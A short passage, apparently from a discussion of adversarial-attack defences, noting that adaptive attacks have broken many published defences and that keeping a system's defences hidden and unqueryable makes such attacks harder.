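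Attackers have broken many published defences by designing new attacks specifically for them. This would be difficult for an attacker who can neither inspect nor query the system, because a rejected picture doesn't reveal which defence stopped it.
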